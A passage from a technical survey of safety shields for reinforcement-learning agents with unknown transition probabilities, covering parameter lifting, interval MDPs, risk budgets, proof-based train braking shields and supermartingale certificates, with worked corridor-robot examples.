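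This growth came mainly from following the border, which even a perfect check would have to do, and less from looser bounds. In another test, Quatmann and colleagues divided each parameter space into 625 equal boxes and did not split them further. For the small vehicle with four parameters, the check labeled 59% of the boxes. Samples showed that another 35% were mixed, so a tighter bound might have settled at most 5% more.

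### Fewer conditions and fewer splits

Heck and colleagues used intervals, which let them drop most of the conditions. Their version accepts any polynomial as a transition probability, parameters that can only be 0 or 1, and boxes that are not graph-preserving. An agent that has tried short 30 times without slipping needs such boxes, because its interval for p runs from 0 to about 0.1.

Such boxes are difficult because the probability can jump at the edge. In one of their examples, the probability of reaching the target is p for p below 1, but drops to 0 at p = 1. The program therefore first looks for groups of states in which the interval chain could stay forever. It merges each group into one state and adds the option of never reaching the target from that state.

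The new interval version also helps when a state has many successors, each with its own unknown probability, as in a model that an agent learns from counts. The 2016 method needs a separate choice for every combination of bounds. It took 126 seconds for a state with 23 successors and ran out of memory with 24. The interval version took less than a second for up to 32 successors. On models that both can handle, the interval version takes 1.46 times as long on average.

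Heck and colleagues also reduced the number of splits by changing the model before lifting it. Consider a chain that reaches its target only if three steps in a row succeed, with probabilities p, 1−p and q, where p lies between 0.3 and 0.6 and q between 0.6 and 0.7. The true maximum is 0.5 · 0.5 · 0.7 = 0.175. Lifting lets p be 0.6 at one step and 0.3 at the next, which gives 0.6 · 0.7 · 0.7 = 0.294. Proving that the probability stays below 0.2 then takes at least six checks. If the program first combines the two steps that depend on p into one with probability p(1−p), it can use that step's true maximum of 0.25, and a single check gives the exact maximum for the chain.

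This "big-step" transformation finds parts of the model that have no loops and depend on one parameter, and replaces each with direct transitions. It never increases the number of boxes. On one model with 100 parameters, the program finished in two seconds with a single box, whereas without the transformation it ran for more than an hour with only five parameters. The gain depends on the model's structure. In the NAND circuit, the transformation sped up some boxes considerably, but for others it took more time than it saved.

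So there is no fixed limit on the number of parameters. Gall, Hasuo and Seiller write in *Log-Derivative Trick for Parametric Markov Chains* (2026) that tools which search the whole parameter space rarely handle more than dozens of parameters. Their own method follows the slope of the probability, estimated from simulated runs, and works for far larger models. Such a search can show that a box is unsafe by finding a dangerous value in it. Failing to find one does not prove that the box is safe, so a shield cannot use the search to allow an action.

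*Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability* (van de Glind, Volk and Willemse, 2026) also applies lifting to continuous-time models, which combine choices, chance and random waiting times. It checks whether the system reaches a state within a time limit, such as five seconds. The paper's program divides time into short steps of length δ, which gives a parametric MDP, and then solves the lifted game.

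The time steps add an error that splitting a box does not reduce. If events happen at a rate of at most two per second, the error bound for a five-second horizon with δ = 0.001 is about 0.01. Suppose lifting gives bounds of 0.042 and 0.046 for a box, and θ is 0.05. With the added error, even the lower bound exceeds θ, so no smaller box within it would pass. The program detects this case and shortens the time step instead. Reducing the error tenfold makes each box take about ten times as long to check.

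Van de Glind and colleagues aimed to cover 99.99% of the parameter space within 15 minutes. A model with one parameter and 187 states took 336 seconds. In three models with two parameters and up to 1,675 states, between 0.7% and 2.2% of the space was undecided at the end. In one with 4,600 states, about 27% was undecided.

### A table of boxes as a shield

A program can compute such a partition once and use it as a shield. For each box, a table lists the actions the agent may take in each state. When new data arrive, the program looks up the current confidence box, which contains the parameter values that are still plausible, and reads off the allowed actions.

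All 8,000 state-action pairs can share the same boxes, because solving the game for one box gives an upper bound on the risk of every action in every state. The second calculation, in which both players minimise, gives a lower bound. The program splits a box only if too many pairs in it are undecided. If the table stores the bounds themselves, engineers can change θ later, and the fallback can pick the action with the lowest upper bound when no action meets the threshold.

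For the corridor with θ = 0.05, repeated halving gives a table like this:

| Action | Allowed | Undecided | Too risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| short | p up to 0.203 | p between 0.203 and 0.234 | p above 0.234 |
| long | q up to 0.047 | q between 0.047 and 0.063 | q above 0.063 |

If the confidence box has p between 0.08 and 0.13 and q between 0.07 and 0.12, the shield allows short and blocks long. If p lies between 0.15 and 0.25, the box straddles the border, so some plausible values make short too risky. The shield then blocks short until more data shrink the box.

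How long this takes depends on how far the true p is from the border at 0.205. If p is 0.1, a 95% interval typically lies below the border after about 30 attempts. If p is 0.19, this takes about 2,800 attempts, or about 3,400 if the shield also waits for the interval to leave the undecided strip. But the robot learns about p only by taking short. If the shield blocks short in the meantime, the interval never shrinks, so the robot needs another source of data, such as a simulator or supervised trials.

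When the confidence box touches an undecided part, the program can block the action or check the confidence box itself. Suppose p lies between 0.205 and 0.21 and q between 0.005 and 0.01. The table has no answer for the action short, but solving the game for this small box gives a risk of at most 0.046, so the shield can allow short. The program can add this result to the table, making the table finer where the estimates fall.

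If a confidence box spans several accepting boxes, the agent can face the same problem as the robot at the door, because each accepting box may rely on a different later policy. Solving the game for the whole confidence box avoids this problem.

Memory and preparation time both grow with the number of boxes. With two bits for each of 8,000 state-action pairs, a table of 100 boxes takes 200 kilobytes, and a table for the small vehicle's 621,175 boxes would take about 1.2 gigabytes. Preparing each box requires solving at least one game or MDP of about the same size as the original model. For the large vehicle, this took an average of 44 seconds per box, including the time to build the model. A table with 37 boxes therefore takes more computation than ten rounds of resynthesis, unless solving a box is much faster than an ordinary synthesis.

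With so few updates, it is faster to skip the table and solve the game for the current confidence box after each update. This still recomputes the shield every time, but the result holds for all plausible values instead of a single estimate.

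## Shields rebuilt from learned models, 2021 to 2026

Published adaptive shields also recompute after each update, and using a shield prepared in advance would have to take less time than that recomputation. Some adaptive shields learn new states as well as new probabilities, which would require starting the preparation again.

### Models that gain states

In a 2021 conference paper on a traffic light shield, Pranger and colleagues describe a junction by the number of cars waiting on each of its four roads and the controller's next command. Queues have no maximum length, so the full model has infinitely many states. They make it finite by setting a cut-off for each road and counting any longer queue as equal to the cut-off. With a cut-off of 3 on every road and two possible commands, the model has 4⁴ · 2 = 512 states.

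In the simulations, the program replaces the shield every 500 seconds. If a queue has exceeded its cut-off since the last update, the program raises the cut-off before computing the new shield. In one simulation, traffic suddenly shifted so that 65% of the cars came along one road. Within 4,500 seconds, the four cut-offs rose from 3 each to 8, 7, 11 and 4, which increased the number of states to 8,640.

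At each new observation, the program multiplies the old counts for that state and action by a factor, 0.3 in this simulation, so that outdated traffic data soon has little effect. After a while, the latest observation makes up 70% of the estimate. Because the estimated probabilities never settle, a table prepared in advance would have to cover the whole parameter space, not just the region around one true value.

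Pranger and colleagues can compute a new shield quickly. It took 0.22 seconds with a cut-off of 10 on every road (29,282 states) and 15.5 seconds with a cut-off of 30 (about 1.8 million states). Their method treats the controller as random. An earlier method by Avni and others treated it as an opponent and had to solve a game, which took 632 seconds at a cut-off of 9, compared with 0.16 seconds for the newer method at the same cut-off. Pranger and colleagues also suggest skipping updates when a statistical test on the average queue lengths finds no change in the traffic.

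Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, learn the states themselves. They start with a single state in which nothing bad can happen, so the first shield allows everything. After every 1,000 episodes, the program learns a new model from all the episodes so far:

1. Build a tree. Each episode is a sequence of actions and observations, and episodes that begin in the same way share a branch.
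2. Merge nodes. Two nodes become one state if a statistical test finds no difference between what happened after them.
3. Turn the counts on the branches into probabilities.

The experiments used 24 gridworlds with slippery ground and pits, in three shapes and eight sizes. The agent observed only the type of ground and the directions of any adjacent pits. The shield looked two steps ahead and allowed an action if its probability of avoiding the pits was at least 95% of the best action's probability. Each run had 30 rounds of 1,000 episodes.

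In the smaller worlds, and in all sizes of one shape, the shield made hardly any difference. In several larger worlds where the way to the goal leads past pits, shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, while unshielded agents took about twice as long. In the largest worlds of this shape, unshielded agents did not reach the goal consistently even after 30,000 episodes. But an agent has to fall into some pits before the model can contain them, so this kind of shield reduces accidents during learning but does not eliminate them.

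### When the graph changes

The number of states in the learned models generally grew from round to round. Suppose the corridor's entrance and ledge look the same to the robot's sensors. With little data, the statistical test may merge them into one state. If the robot always takes short and p = 0.1, the merged state has a risk of 0.011, which is right for the entrance but a tenth of the risk on the ledge. Once more data separate the two states, a formula computed for the merged model gives no value for the ledge, and a table of boxes has no entry for it.

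A new transition can be harder to notice. Suppose the long route turns out to have a spot where the robot slides down to the ledge with probability r. The corridor's old map gives the risk of long as q, so it allows long at p = 0.25 and q = 0.03. If r = 0.2, the risk is actually q plus 0.2 times the ledge's risk of 0.31, or about 0.092. The old map still allows long because neither p nor q has changed.

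Transitions that disappear cause fewer problems. Hahn and colleagues' formula often stays correct when a probability falls to zero, and Heck and colleagues' version of parameter lifting accepts boxes that include zero. An engineer could therefore include every transition that might exist and let the data reduce most of their probabilities to almost zero, but the model would then have many more unknowns. One gridworld used by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues has 225 states and five actions. If each action leads to at most five cells, the model has at most 5,625 transitions, but if any cell could follow any other, it has 253,125. To allow for new states, the engineer would also need to know their maximum number in advance.

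### A known graph with unknown probabilities

Brorholt and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the graph is known. They compare three ways to turn counts into a model:

- MAP, short for "maximum a posteriori", gives a single number. With their settings, it amounts to adding nine imaginary observations of each possible outcome to the counts.
- PAC gives an interval around the estimate. The intervals are wide enough that, with a probability of at least 90%, all of them contain the true values.
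- LUI, short for "linearly updating intervals", starts with a wide interval and gives it the weight of ten observations, or five if the data contradict it. Each bound is then a weighted average of the old bound and the observed frequency.

The table shows the results of applying them to the slip probability p in the corridor when the robot slips in exactly 10% of its attempts. The PAC intervals are centred on the observed frequency, and LUI starts with the interval from 0 to 1.

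| Attempts | MAP | PAC | LUI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.289 | 0 to 0.446 | 0.067 to 0.400 |
| 200 | 0.133 | 0 to 0.209 | 0.095 to 0.143 |
| 1,000 | 0.107 | 0.051 to 0.149 | 0.099 to 0.109 |

A shield that uses the upper bound allows short when that bound falls below about 0.205, which takes about 75 attempts with LUI and about 220 with PAC. LUI is faster because it gives no statistical guarantee. After 1,000 attempts, its interval is about a quarter as wide as an ordinary 95% confidence interval, so it will often exclude the true value. LUI is nevertheless the default in the experiments.

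A shield that uses intervals assumes the worst probabilities they allow by default, but it can assume the best instead. Assuming the worst can keep the agent from collecting the data it needs, so Brorholt and colleagues let the agent ignore the shield in 5% of its moves and pick at random from all actions. When they restricted these random moves to actions the shield allowed, the agent missed better routes in two of the five environments.

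Each configuration was repeated 100 times. The table shows the results with the default settings. The last column gives the probability that the final policy produces an unsafe episode.

| Environment | Task | States | Mean reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | keep vertical distance from another plane | 1,665 | 14.89 | 8.3% |
| Antlion | walk around a predator | 400 | 5.27 | 4.5% |
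| Sinkholes | reach goals between holes | 400 | 57.05 | 3.6% |
| Crossroads | choose a safe or a rewarding road | 202 | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| Gravity | visit checkpoints near a gravity well | 2,000 | 8.27 | 3.9% |

The shield helps most where unsafe behavior earns more reward. Without the shield, the final policy earned higher rewards in both crossroads and gravity, but it was unsafe in 40.1% and 99.2% of episodes, respectively, despite a penalty for accidents. In gravity, a shield computed from the true probabilities gave a reward of 19.86, with 4.5% of episodes unsafe. The learned shield was about as safe but gave less than half the reward, so in this case not knowing the probabilities mainly reduced the reward.

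In the aircraft environment, the unsafe share is well above 5%. The other plane moves at random, and learning its movement takes a lot of data, so the shield mostly relied on its fallback. Brorholt and colleagues also found that the agent can get stuck on a mediocre route. It has taken that route often, so the intervals are narrow and the route looks safe, while a better route looks dangerous because its intervals are still wide.

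The shield also has to look far enough ahead. In crossroads, a shield that looked ahead 75 steps or fewer let the agent choose the dangerous road, and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe, the same rate as without a shield. When the shield looked ahead 100 steps, no episodes were unsafe. Shortening the lookahead to keep a parametric formula small could therefore remove the protection.

Brorholt and colleagues also tried between five and 40 updates per run instead of the usual ten, and no single number was best in every environment. They don't report how long these computationally demanding updates take.

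### Robust value iteration

With intervals, each update requires the risk of every action under the worst probabilities that the intervals allow. Robust value iteration computes it in much the same way as a model checker computes an ordinary risk. It starts with a value of 1 for bad states and 0 for all others, and repeatedly replaces the value V(s) of every other state s by

min over actions a of [ max over P of Σ P(s′) · V(s′) ],

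where P ranges over all probability distributions within the intervals for s and a, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. An ordinary model checker does the same without the maximum, because P is known.

The maximum is easy to find. Suppose an action has three possible next states, with these values and intervals:

| Next state | Current value | Interval | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
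| A | 0.5 | 0.05 to 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.3 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.5 |

The program gives each next state its lower bound, which uses 0.65 of the probability. It then adds probability from the remaining 0.35 to the most dangerous state until that state reaches its upper bound, and moves to the next most dangerous. So A gets 0.15 more and B gets the last 0.2. The worst-case value is 0.2 · 0.5 + 0.3 · 0.1 = 0.13. Estimates of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.65 would give 0.075.

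With four possible next states, an ordinary update takes four multiplications. The robust version adds about five comparisons to sort the states and a few subtractions. Galesloot and colleagues refer to a bisection method for this step and note that both PRISM and Storm can do the whole calculation. The calculation can need more rounds if the worst case keeps the agent in loops for longer, but each round takes little more time than an ordinary one.

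This works because every state-action pair has its own intervals, so the program can choose the worst probabilities for each pair separately. For the corridor with p between 0.08 and 0.13 and q between 0.07 and 0.12, this gives a risk of 0.019 for short and 0.12 for long.

### A shield with a risk budget

A shield that judges each action separately can let a whole run exceed θ, as in the corridor at p = 0.21 and q = 0.01. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prevent this by giving the agent a budget of risk for the whole run. At each step, the agent picks an action and assigns a budget to every possible next state. The shield accepts the choice if it meets two conditions:

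- Each next state gets at least as much budget as the lowest risk achievable from there.
- The average of the assigned budgets, under the worst probabilities in the intervals, is no higher than the current budget.

If the robot starts with a budget of 0.05 and knows both probabilities, it can take short. Short leads to the ledge with probability 0.21, so the ledge can get a budget of up to 0.05 / 0.21, or about 0.238, which covers the risk of 0.218 there. A crash from the ledge uses up 0.21, and the remaining 0.028 goes to the return, which has probability 0.79. The robot is then back at the entrance with a budget of about 0.036. Short has a risk of 0.046, so the robot can no longer choose it with certainty. It can take long, or it can choose at random, picking short with a probability of up to about 0.71.

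Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that this shield is sound, meaning that every policy that follows it keeps the whole run within the limit for all probabilities in the intervals. They also prove that it is optimal, in the sense that if the shield uses the exact lowest risks, every safe policy has a counterpart under the shield that earns practically the same reward. This is compatible with Heck and colleagues' proof that no shield can both guarantee safety and leave every safe policy unchanged, because here the agent has to add budgets to its policy.

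The shield needs only upper bounds on the lowest risks, and these are easy to check. A list of values are all valid upper bounds if one more round of robust value iteration would not increase any of them. In the corridor with p up to 0.13, suitable bounds are 0.02 for the entrance and 0.15 for the ledge. One more round gives 0.13 · 0.15 = 0.0195 for short at the entrance and 0.13 + 0.87 · 0.02 = 0.1474 on the ledge, and neither result exceeds its bound.

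The experiments used between 10 and 20,000 simulator samples for each state and action to compute intervals with an overall confidence of 95%. In one version the graph was known, and in the other only the smallest probability that any transition can have was known, which lets a program rule out unseen transitions after enough samples. The environments were two variants each of a video buffer, a gridworld with bombs, and Pac-Man.

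The robust shields met the required safety level wherever the program could construct them. With few samples, the intervals were sometimes too wide for a robust shield to exist, as in the slippery version of Pac-Man. A shield based on single-number estimates often missed the safety level with small and medium samples, though its rewards were often high. With more samples, the rewards under the robust shields approached those under a shield built from the true probabilities.

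These measurements are weak evidence of safety because each evaluation used only 15 episodes and three random seeds, so the guarantee depends mainly on the proof. The implementation simplifies the choice of budgets by adding the same margin to every next state's minimum. This simplified shield is still safe but may exclude some safe policies that the full shield would allow.

### Shields from a fixed dataset

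Galesloot and colleagues consider an agent that must improve on an earlier policy using only a record of that policy's behaviour. They compute an interval MDP from the record, run robust value iteration, and remove the actions that miss the threshold before improving the policy.

The experiments tested the shield on random MDPs with 50 states, a boat near a waterfall, a frozen lake with holes, and a Pac-Man maze with about 118,000 states, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. The shield helped most with small datasets. In Pac-Man, the worst 1% of runs with the shield earned more on average than all runs without it, at every dataset size.

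The intervals use Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an observed frequency can be from the true probability. Narrowing all 800 intervals of a random MDP to ±0.05 with 90% confidence takes about 1,900 observations of each state-action pair. The inequality applies to raw frequencies, but Galesloot and colleagues centre the intervals on smoothed estimates, so the stated confidence is not exact for small counts.

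### What preparation would have to save

Preparation is worthwhile only if it takes less time than it saves over all updates. With a fixed dataset, the program computes the shield only once, and preparing a shield for many possible models is very unlikely to take less time than computing it for one. This also applies to the shields of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, who collect all samples before computing the shield.

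Even with many updates, resynthesis can take little time in total. A traffic light that updates its shield every 500 seconds makes about 63,000 updates in a year. With a cut-off of 10, these updates together take less than four hours of computation, on a processor that would otherwise be idle. By contrast, ten updates of the shield for Jansen and colleagues' largest Pac-Man maze would take 55 hours.

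When every transition has its own unknown probability, checking one box in a table of boxes is the same calculation as robust value iteration on an interval MDP. The table therefore saves time only if it has fewer boxes than the run has updates.

Such a small table is unlikely to be useful because there are too many unknowns. A random MDP in the experiments by Galesloot and colleagues has 50 states, with four actions per state and four possible outcomes per action. The four probabilities add up to 1, so three are independent, which gives up to 600 unknowns. Leaving out the goal and the five traps, where the outcome has already been decided, still leaves 528. Halving the range of each of the 600 unknowns once would give 2⁶⁰⁰ boxes, a number with 181 digits.

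In a model with loops, 600 separate parameters far exceed the usual limit, which Gall and colleagues put at dozens. Hutschenreiter and colleagues' solvers timed out at 56.

The number of parameters can be misleading when the environment is simpler than its estimator. In the 225-state gridworld, the agent slips with a probability of 0.1 almost everywhere, and when it slips, each of the other four actions is equally likely. One parameter can describe all the slipping, but a program that estimates every state and action separately has up to 4,500 unknowns. A parametric shield would be much more practical if the model recorded which transitions share a probability.

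Resynthesis can also take less computation. A program can skip updates when nothing has changed, and otherwise check the old risk bounds against the new intervals in a single round of robust value iteration. If the new intervals lie inside the old ones, this check is unnecessary because the old bounds remain valid. The old shield is then still safe, though it may block more actions than necessary, so the agent can keep using it until a new one is ready.

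No published system appears to compute a probabilistic shield for a finite MDP as a function of its unknown transition probabilities. In their overview of adaptive shields, Brorholt and colleagues name only two that use known parametric dynamics to adapt to a changing environment. One comes from *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). It contains symbolic bounds on unknown quantities and becomes less strict as the agent learns more about them, but its models are differential equations for physical systems such as trains, not finite MDPs. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025), the parameters belong to the safety specification, as the title indicates. A parametric shield for finite MDPs may be missing because the number of unknowns is large, or because nobody has yet tried to compute one for small models with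 few parameters, where it could work.

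## Shields proved safe for every parameter value, 2025 and 2026

For systems described by differential equations, such as trains, engineers can already prepare a shield once and then only evaluate it. The shield in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* is an inequality that each action must satisfy, with the bounds on the unknown quantities as variables. When new measurements tighten a bound, the program inserts the new number and changes nothing else. Feng and colleagues note that precomputing a shield for every possible model, as region tables do for finite models, would worsen the scaling problems of model checking, and their method uses a proof instead.

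### The braking condition

In their main example, a train has to stop before a given point. In every control cycle, which lasts at most T seconds, the agent commands an acceleration u, where u = −B is full braking. The train's true acceleration is m·u + c, with m and c unknown. Worn brakes could lower m, for instance, and a downhill track could raise c. The program is given only that m lies between m₁ and m₂ and that c is at most c₂.

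The shield allows a command if the train could follow it for a whole cycle and still stop in time:

v·T + a·T²/2 + (v + a·T)² / (2b) ≤ d.

Here v is the speed and d is the distance left. The highest acceleration the command can cause is a = m₂·u + c₂, and the weakest deceleration under full braking is b = m₁·B − c₂. The first two terms give the distance covered during the cycle, and the last term gives the braking distance after the cycle.

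Suppose the train moves at 20 m/s, with T = 1 s and B = 1 m/s², and the agent commands u = 0.5 m/s².

| Bounds | m | c at most | a | b | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 381 m |
| Tight | 0.95 to 1.05 | 0.05 | 0.575 | 0.9 | 255 m |
| Exact | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 230 m |

With 350 m left, the shield blocks the command under the loose bounds and allows it under the tight ones. Tighter bounds can only lower a and raise b, so the shield still allows every command it would have allowed under looser bounds in the same situation.

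The condition as printed is correct only if u is zero or positive. For gentle braking, m₂ overstates how much the train slows down. With the loose bounds, 350 m left and u = −0.25, the formula uses a deceleration of 0.1 and gives a required distance of just under 350 m, so the shield allows the command. But if m = 0.8 and c = 0.2, the train doesn't slow down, and after one second it has 330 m left and needs 333 m to stop. Using m₁ for negative commands fixes this. A proof assistant has checked every proof for the four case studies, but this example is not one of them.

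### What the expert proves and the program measures

The proof needs an invariant, which is a condition that holds at the start and that every control cycle preserves. For the train, it is v² / (2b) ≤ d, meaning that the train can still stop in time if it brakes fully from now on. Before the system runs, an expert has to prove the following:

- The invariant implies safety.
- Every command that the shield allows preserves the invariant, for all values of the unknowns within the bounds.
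- At least one command is always allowed.
- Tighter bounds never make the invariant fail.
- Each rule for computing a bound from measurements is correct.

The proofs use differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that control physical processes, and a proof assistant called KeYmaera X checks them.

At run time, the program measures the true acceleration with random noise of a known size. It estimates m from two measurements at different commands by dividing the difference in acceleration by the difference in command. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s² and the commands are 0 and 0.5, the estimate from one pair has a standard deviation of 0.14, and the average of 220 pairs has a standard deviation of about 0.0095. A margin of 0.05 is then about 5.2 standard deviations, which a normally distributed error exceeds in a given direction with a probability of one in ten million.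 If the average is 1, the program can therefore set m₂ to 1.05 and m₁ to 0.95, each with that chance of being wrong. For c₂, 28 measurements at u = 0 are enough for a margin of 0.05.

Each of these three updates uses 10⁻⁷ of a safety budget, the total probability of failure that the engineers accept. If the budget is 10⁻⁶, 7 · 10⁻⁷ remains after all three. If an update would use more than remains, the program skips it and keeps the old bound. The probability that any bound is ever wrong is therefore at most the budget.

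This calculation would fail if the agent could choose among measurements after seeing them, because it could then keep only the favourable ones. To prevent this, a separate policy that can't see the measured values decides when to update a bound, how much budget to spend and which measurements to average. The program also never reuses a measurement in a later cycle, because the agent's next state may depend on what it learned from that measurement, and reuse would then allow an indirect form of the same selection.

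The main theorem is that the system stays safe throughout a run of any length with probability at least 1 minus the budget, whatever the agent tries to do. It assumes that the initial bounds are correct, that the invariant holds at the start, and that the equations and the noise model describe the real system.

Under a risk threshold θ in an MDP, the corridor robot can crash even if it knows p exactly. A train with correct bounds cannot pass its stopping point, so its only risk comes from a wrong bound. The budget limits that risk for the whole run, which prevents individually acceptable actions from adding up to an unacceptable risk, as they can in the corridor.

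### Four case studies

Two of the case studies extend the train example to a track whose unknown slope varies with position. The shield relies on a known limit k on how much the slope's effect can change per metre, so a measurement in one place also bounds the effect nearby.

In the first case study, full braking gives a deceleration of 4 m/s², the slope can reduce this by up to 3 m/s², and k is 0.0025. In the worst case, a train travelling at 30 m/s decelerates at 1 m/s² and needs 450 m to stop. If measurements show that the slope has no effect at the train's position, its effect over the next 450 m is at most 0.0025 · 450, or about 1.1 m/s². The train then decelerates at no less than about 2.9 m/s² and can stop within 157 m.

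In the third case study, a robot must find a bridge over a river at night, using a lamp that reveals the bridge's position only from within 5 m. In the fourth, an aircraft must avoid an intruder that may or may not follow the rules of a collision avoidance system. Two independent tests can indicate that the intruder follows the rules, and each has a 10⁻⁴ probability of doing so wrongly. The budget per episode is 10⁻⁷, so one positive test is not enough, but two together have an error probability of 10⁻⁸, which is within the budget.

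The table gives averages over three training runs. The fixed shield never updates its bounds, although its agent receives the same inferred bounds as an input. No shielded agent crashed, so the crash columns refer only to the unshielded agent.

| Case study | Return, no shield | Return, adaptive shield | Return, fixed shield | Crashes in training | Crashes in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 110.7 | 1.3 |
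| Train on varied tracks, low noise | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 102.7 | 0.0 |
| Train on varied tracks, high noise | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94.3 | 0.7 |
| Robot at the river | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 325.7 | 0.7 |
| Aircraft | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987.0 | 25.0 |

The adaptive shield recovers most of the return that the fixed shield loses. At the river, the fixed shield never lets the robot cross, because the robot is never certain enough where the bridge is. With the adaptive shield, the robot learns to walk to the river, switch on the lamp and follow the bank until it finds the bridge. The corridor robot has no safe way to learn about p, because it can do so only by taking the risk.

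On the varied tracks, the best way to use the budget depended on the noise. Updating the bound at every step gave a return of 9.6 with low noise and 6.4 with high noise, while updating it every 20 steps gave 8.5 with low noise and 8.7 with high noise. A learned policy reached 9.1 in both settings.

The absence of crashes is weak evidence for the guarantee, because with budgets this small one would expect none in a few thousand episodes. Larger budgets test it better. With a budget of 0.1 per episode, the train on varied tracks with high noise crashed 124 times in training, which is at most about 3% of the episodes and well within the 10% allowed. With a budget of 0.001 it crashed 0.3 times on average, and with smaller budgets it never crashed. In the aircraft study, reducing the budget from 0.1 to 10⁻⁹ lowered the return from 10.1 to 6.0.

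### The price of a proof

Feng and colleagues' shield added only 0.4 to 2.4 milliseconds per step in the experiments, at most 15% of the training time, even though they wrote it in unoptimised Python. Most of that time went into updating the bounds. Checking the action and finding a replacement if necessary took no more than about 0.2 milliseconds. The shields of Brorholt and colleagues, by contrast, require a new round of model checking after every update.

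The preparation takes a person's time instead of computing time. KeYmaera X proved 27 of the 32 statements from the case studies automatically or with trivial help, and an experienced user can prove each of the others in under an hour. These figures leave out the time it takes to find the invariant and the condition on the action, which can require insight that model checking does not. For the sloped track, someone had to see that a rough estimate of the braking distance limits how much the slope can change, and that this limit gives a better estimate.

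The number of states doesn't matter, because a single inequality covers all values of position and speed, which are continuous. This works because the physics is regular enough to describe in a few lines. An MDP whose transitions follow no common rule has no formula comparable to the one for braking distance.

### Hidden parameters inferred by a neural network

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, shield robots without an expert's invariant or equations of motion. Hidden parameters such as friction, mass and gravity change between episodes. Before the agent trains, several neural networks learn typical patterns of motion from 1,000 recorded episodes, and a weighted sum of their outputs predicts the next state. During an episode, the program fits the weights to the latest transitions by least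 squares, which is quick because there are few weights. The agent and the shield both use these weights in place of the hidden parameters.

The shield works as follows:

1. If the robot is far enough from any hazard, let the agent act freely.
2. Otherwise, draw several candidate actions from the agent's policy and predict the next state for each.
3. Subtract a safety margin from each predicted distance to a hazard. The margin grows with recent prediction errors.
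4. Pick at random among the highest-scoring actions that remain safe. If none does, take the one with the best score.

The method for setting the margin, adaptive conformal prediction, aims to keep the share of errors that exceed their bound at a chosen level δ, which was 2% in the experiments. If the errors do exceed it with a probability of at most δ, the long-run share of unsafe steps is at most

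δ + ε(1−δ),

where ε accounts for steps at which the shield finds no safe action. The theorem says only that ε is between 0 and 1, and at ε = 1 the bound is 100%. With ε = 0.05 it is about 7%. If there is always a safe action, it is 2%, which still permits 20 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing ε = 0 would require complete knowledge of the dynamics.

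The shield usually predicts only one or two steps ahead, because prediction errors grow with each step. That can be enough for a slow robot near an obstacle. But a train moving at 20 m/s needs at least 200 m to stop, and a shield that checks only the train's position over the next two seconds covers 40 m of track.

Kwon and colleagues tested two simulated robots on four tasks each, with friction, mass and other parameters outside the range used in training. They combined the shield with a training objective that penalises risky actions. This combination gave a better balance of return and safety than six other methods, even though those methods received the true parameter values. Episodes took 5% to 45% longer than without it. The method avoids both preparing for all parameter values and repeating synthesis, but it provides no proof of safety for any particular value.

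### Certificates that contain the parameters

Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, automate the search for a proof and also allow randomness in the model. Their certificate is a function V of the state and the parameters. To prove that the probability of a crash is at most 0.05 under a given policy, V has to meet four conditions:

- It is never negative.
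- It is at most 1 at the start.
- It is at least 20 in every bad state.
- Its expected value after a step is no higher than its value before.

If a quantity is never negative, starts at 1 or less and doesn't grow on average, its probability of reaching 20 is at most 1/20, which gives the bound of 0.05.

For a corridor robot that always takes short, a certificate V that works for every p up to 0.2 assigns 25p² to the entrance, 25p to the ledge, 20 to a crash and 0 to the goal. From the entrance, the robot reaches the ledge with probability p, so the expected value after the step is p · 25p, which equals the value at the entrance. From the ledge, the expected value after the step is 20p + (1−p) · 25p², which is at most 25p as long as p(1−p) is at most 0.2. The value at the entrance is at most 1 exactly when p is at most 0.2, close to the true limit of 0.205.

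Dividing V by 20 also gives an upper bound on the crash probability for each p. At the entrance, the bound is 1.25p². For p = 0.1 this is 0.0125, compared with an exact probability of 0.011. A certificate can replace a long solution function with a short polynomial that never underestimates the crash probability.

A shield could use V by allowing an action if the expected value of V afterwards is at most 1. For p up to 0.2, this rule allows short at the corridor's entrance, and it allows long if q is at most 0.05. On the ledge, the only move breaks the rule once p exceeds about 0.047, so the shield would need a fallback there. Mallik and Žikelić don't build a shield. Their program returns one policy with each certificate. This policy may depend on the parameters, in which case an agent that doesn't know them cannot follow it.

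The method treats the parameters as a part of the state that never changes, so existing techniques for models without parameters can find certificates. The program fixes the form of V and of the policy, for example a polynomial of a given degree, and a solver looks for suitable coefficients. If the solver finds none for a box of parameter values, the program cuts the box in half. The method also works for models with infinitely many states.

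They tested it on a random walk that starts between 2 and 3 and should reach 90 with a probability of at least 0.9. Each step adds an action between 0 and 0.6, a drift r, and a random number between −0.75 and 0.25 multiplied by a factor w. Both r and w can range from −1 to 1. For r between 0.25 and 0.5 and w = 1, the program chose the action 0.6 throughout and found

V = 0.5r − 3.5 · 10⁻¹⁴ · h,

where h is the current position. For such a target, V has to fall on average until the walk arrives. The certificate contains r, but it would work equally well with the constant 0.125 in place of 0.5r. The task is also easy in this box, because every step moves the walk up by at least 0.1 and it is certain to arrive.

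A second published certificate is wrong as printed. It is meant to show that for r between −0.25 and −0.125, the walk stays at or below 90 with a probability of at least 0.1 whatever the agent does. But at r = −0.125, the action 0.6 moves the walk up by 0.225 per step on average, and V rises with it. Such errors are easy to find because checking a certificate takes only simple arithmetic.

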